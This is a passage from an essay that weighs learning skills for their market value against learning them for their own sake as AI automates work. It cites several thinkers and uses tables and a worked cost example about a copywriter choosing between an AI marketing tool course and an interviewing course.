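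The human-skills argument gives only external reasons to learn a skill, which disappear when a model improves or when too many other people learn the same skill. Internal reasons, such as enjoyment, are much less vulnerable to these changes. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but a club player still enjoys finding a clever move, and someone who copies the program's moves wins without that enjoyment. A hundred people can learn to play the violin well for its own sake even if orchestras have only sixty jobs.

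Vallor finds a similar pattern in the philosopher Albert Borgmann's 1984 account of how cooking revived as a creative and social activity after the microwave oven arrived. Treadmills did not end outdoor running either. Vallor hopes that AI will likewise remind people which activities they value for themselves. These examples are encouraging, but factories ended hand-weaving as a common trade, and only a few enthusiasts keep it up.

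A person can separate the two kinds of reason by asking which skills they would still want if nobody paid for them. Answers will differ, but some are fairly common.

| Skill | What the market now offers | What is left without pay |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign language | Less work for translators | Talking to relatives abroad, reading novels in the original |
| Mathematics | Work that models increasingly do | Understanding why something is true |
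| Listening well | A skill that advocates of human skills recommend | Better friendships and family life |
| Writing product descriptions | Falling prices | Very little, though writing itself offers a great deal |
| Operating one company's AI tool | An advantage until others learn it | Almost nothing |

This list differs from the one that advocates of human skills draw up. It includes mathematics and languages, even though models are good at both, and probably excludes a course in managing stakeholders. Acemoglu and colleagues draw a related distinction in economic terms. They expect mastery of foreign languages to remain useful, although translation is losing its market value.

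The objection is strongest against the skills that advocates recommend most, such as listening and empathy. Someone who learns to listen only to keep a job has no reason to go on listening once the job ends. The motive may also make the skill less effective at work. Readers in Rubin's experiments found the same supportive message more empathic when they thought a person had written it, presumably because they thought somebody meant it. An employee whose warmth is obviously a career strategy could lose some of that benefit.

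Most people have mixed motives, however, and a nurse can care about both patients and salary. MacIntyre himself held that practices cannot last long without institutions such as universities and orchestras, which must deal in money and status, although he thought these could corrupt the practice. If nobody paid illustrators, people would still draw, but fewer would have the time to become very good or teach others.

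Learning for its own sake is also easier for people with time and savings. A clerk who has just lost a job and has children to support needs a skill that pays, and would be right to choose a nursing course over violin lessons, even if the violin is more enjoyable.

Internal reasons for learning a skill, such as interest in it, can help with the practical choice, because nobody knows how long any skill will keep its market value. Suppose a copywriter can take one of two evening courses, each costing $2,000. One teaches a particular AI marketing tool and the other teaches interviewing. Each skill has a 50% chance of bringing in $3,000 in extra pay before models make it worthless, and otherwise brings in nothing. The copywriter has no interest in the marketing tool but would pay $1,500 to learn interviewing as a hobby.

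| Course | If the skill keeps its market value | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marketing tool | $1,000 gain | $2,000 loss | $500 loss |
| Interviewing | $2,500 gain | $500 loss | $1,000 gain |

The two courses are equally good bets on the labour market, so enjoyment alone makes interviewing the better choice. It would be the worse choice for someone who hated talking to strangers, even if employers rated the skill very highly.
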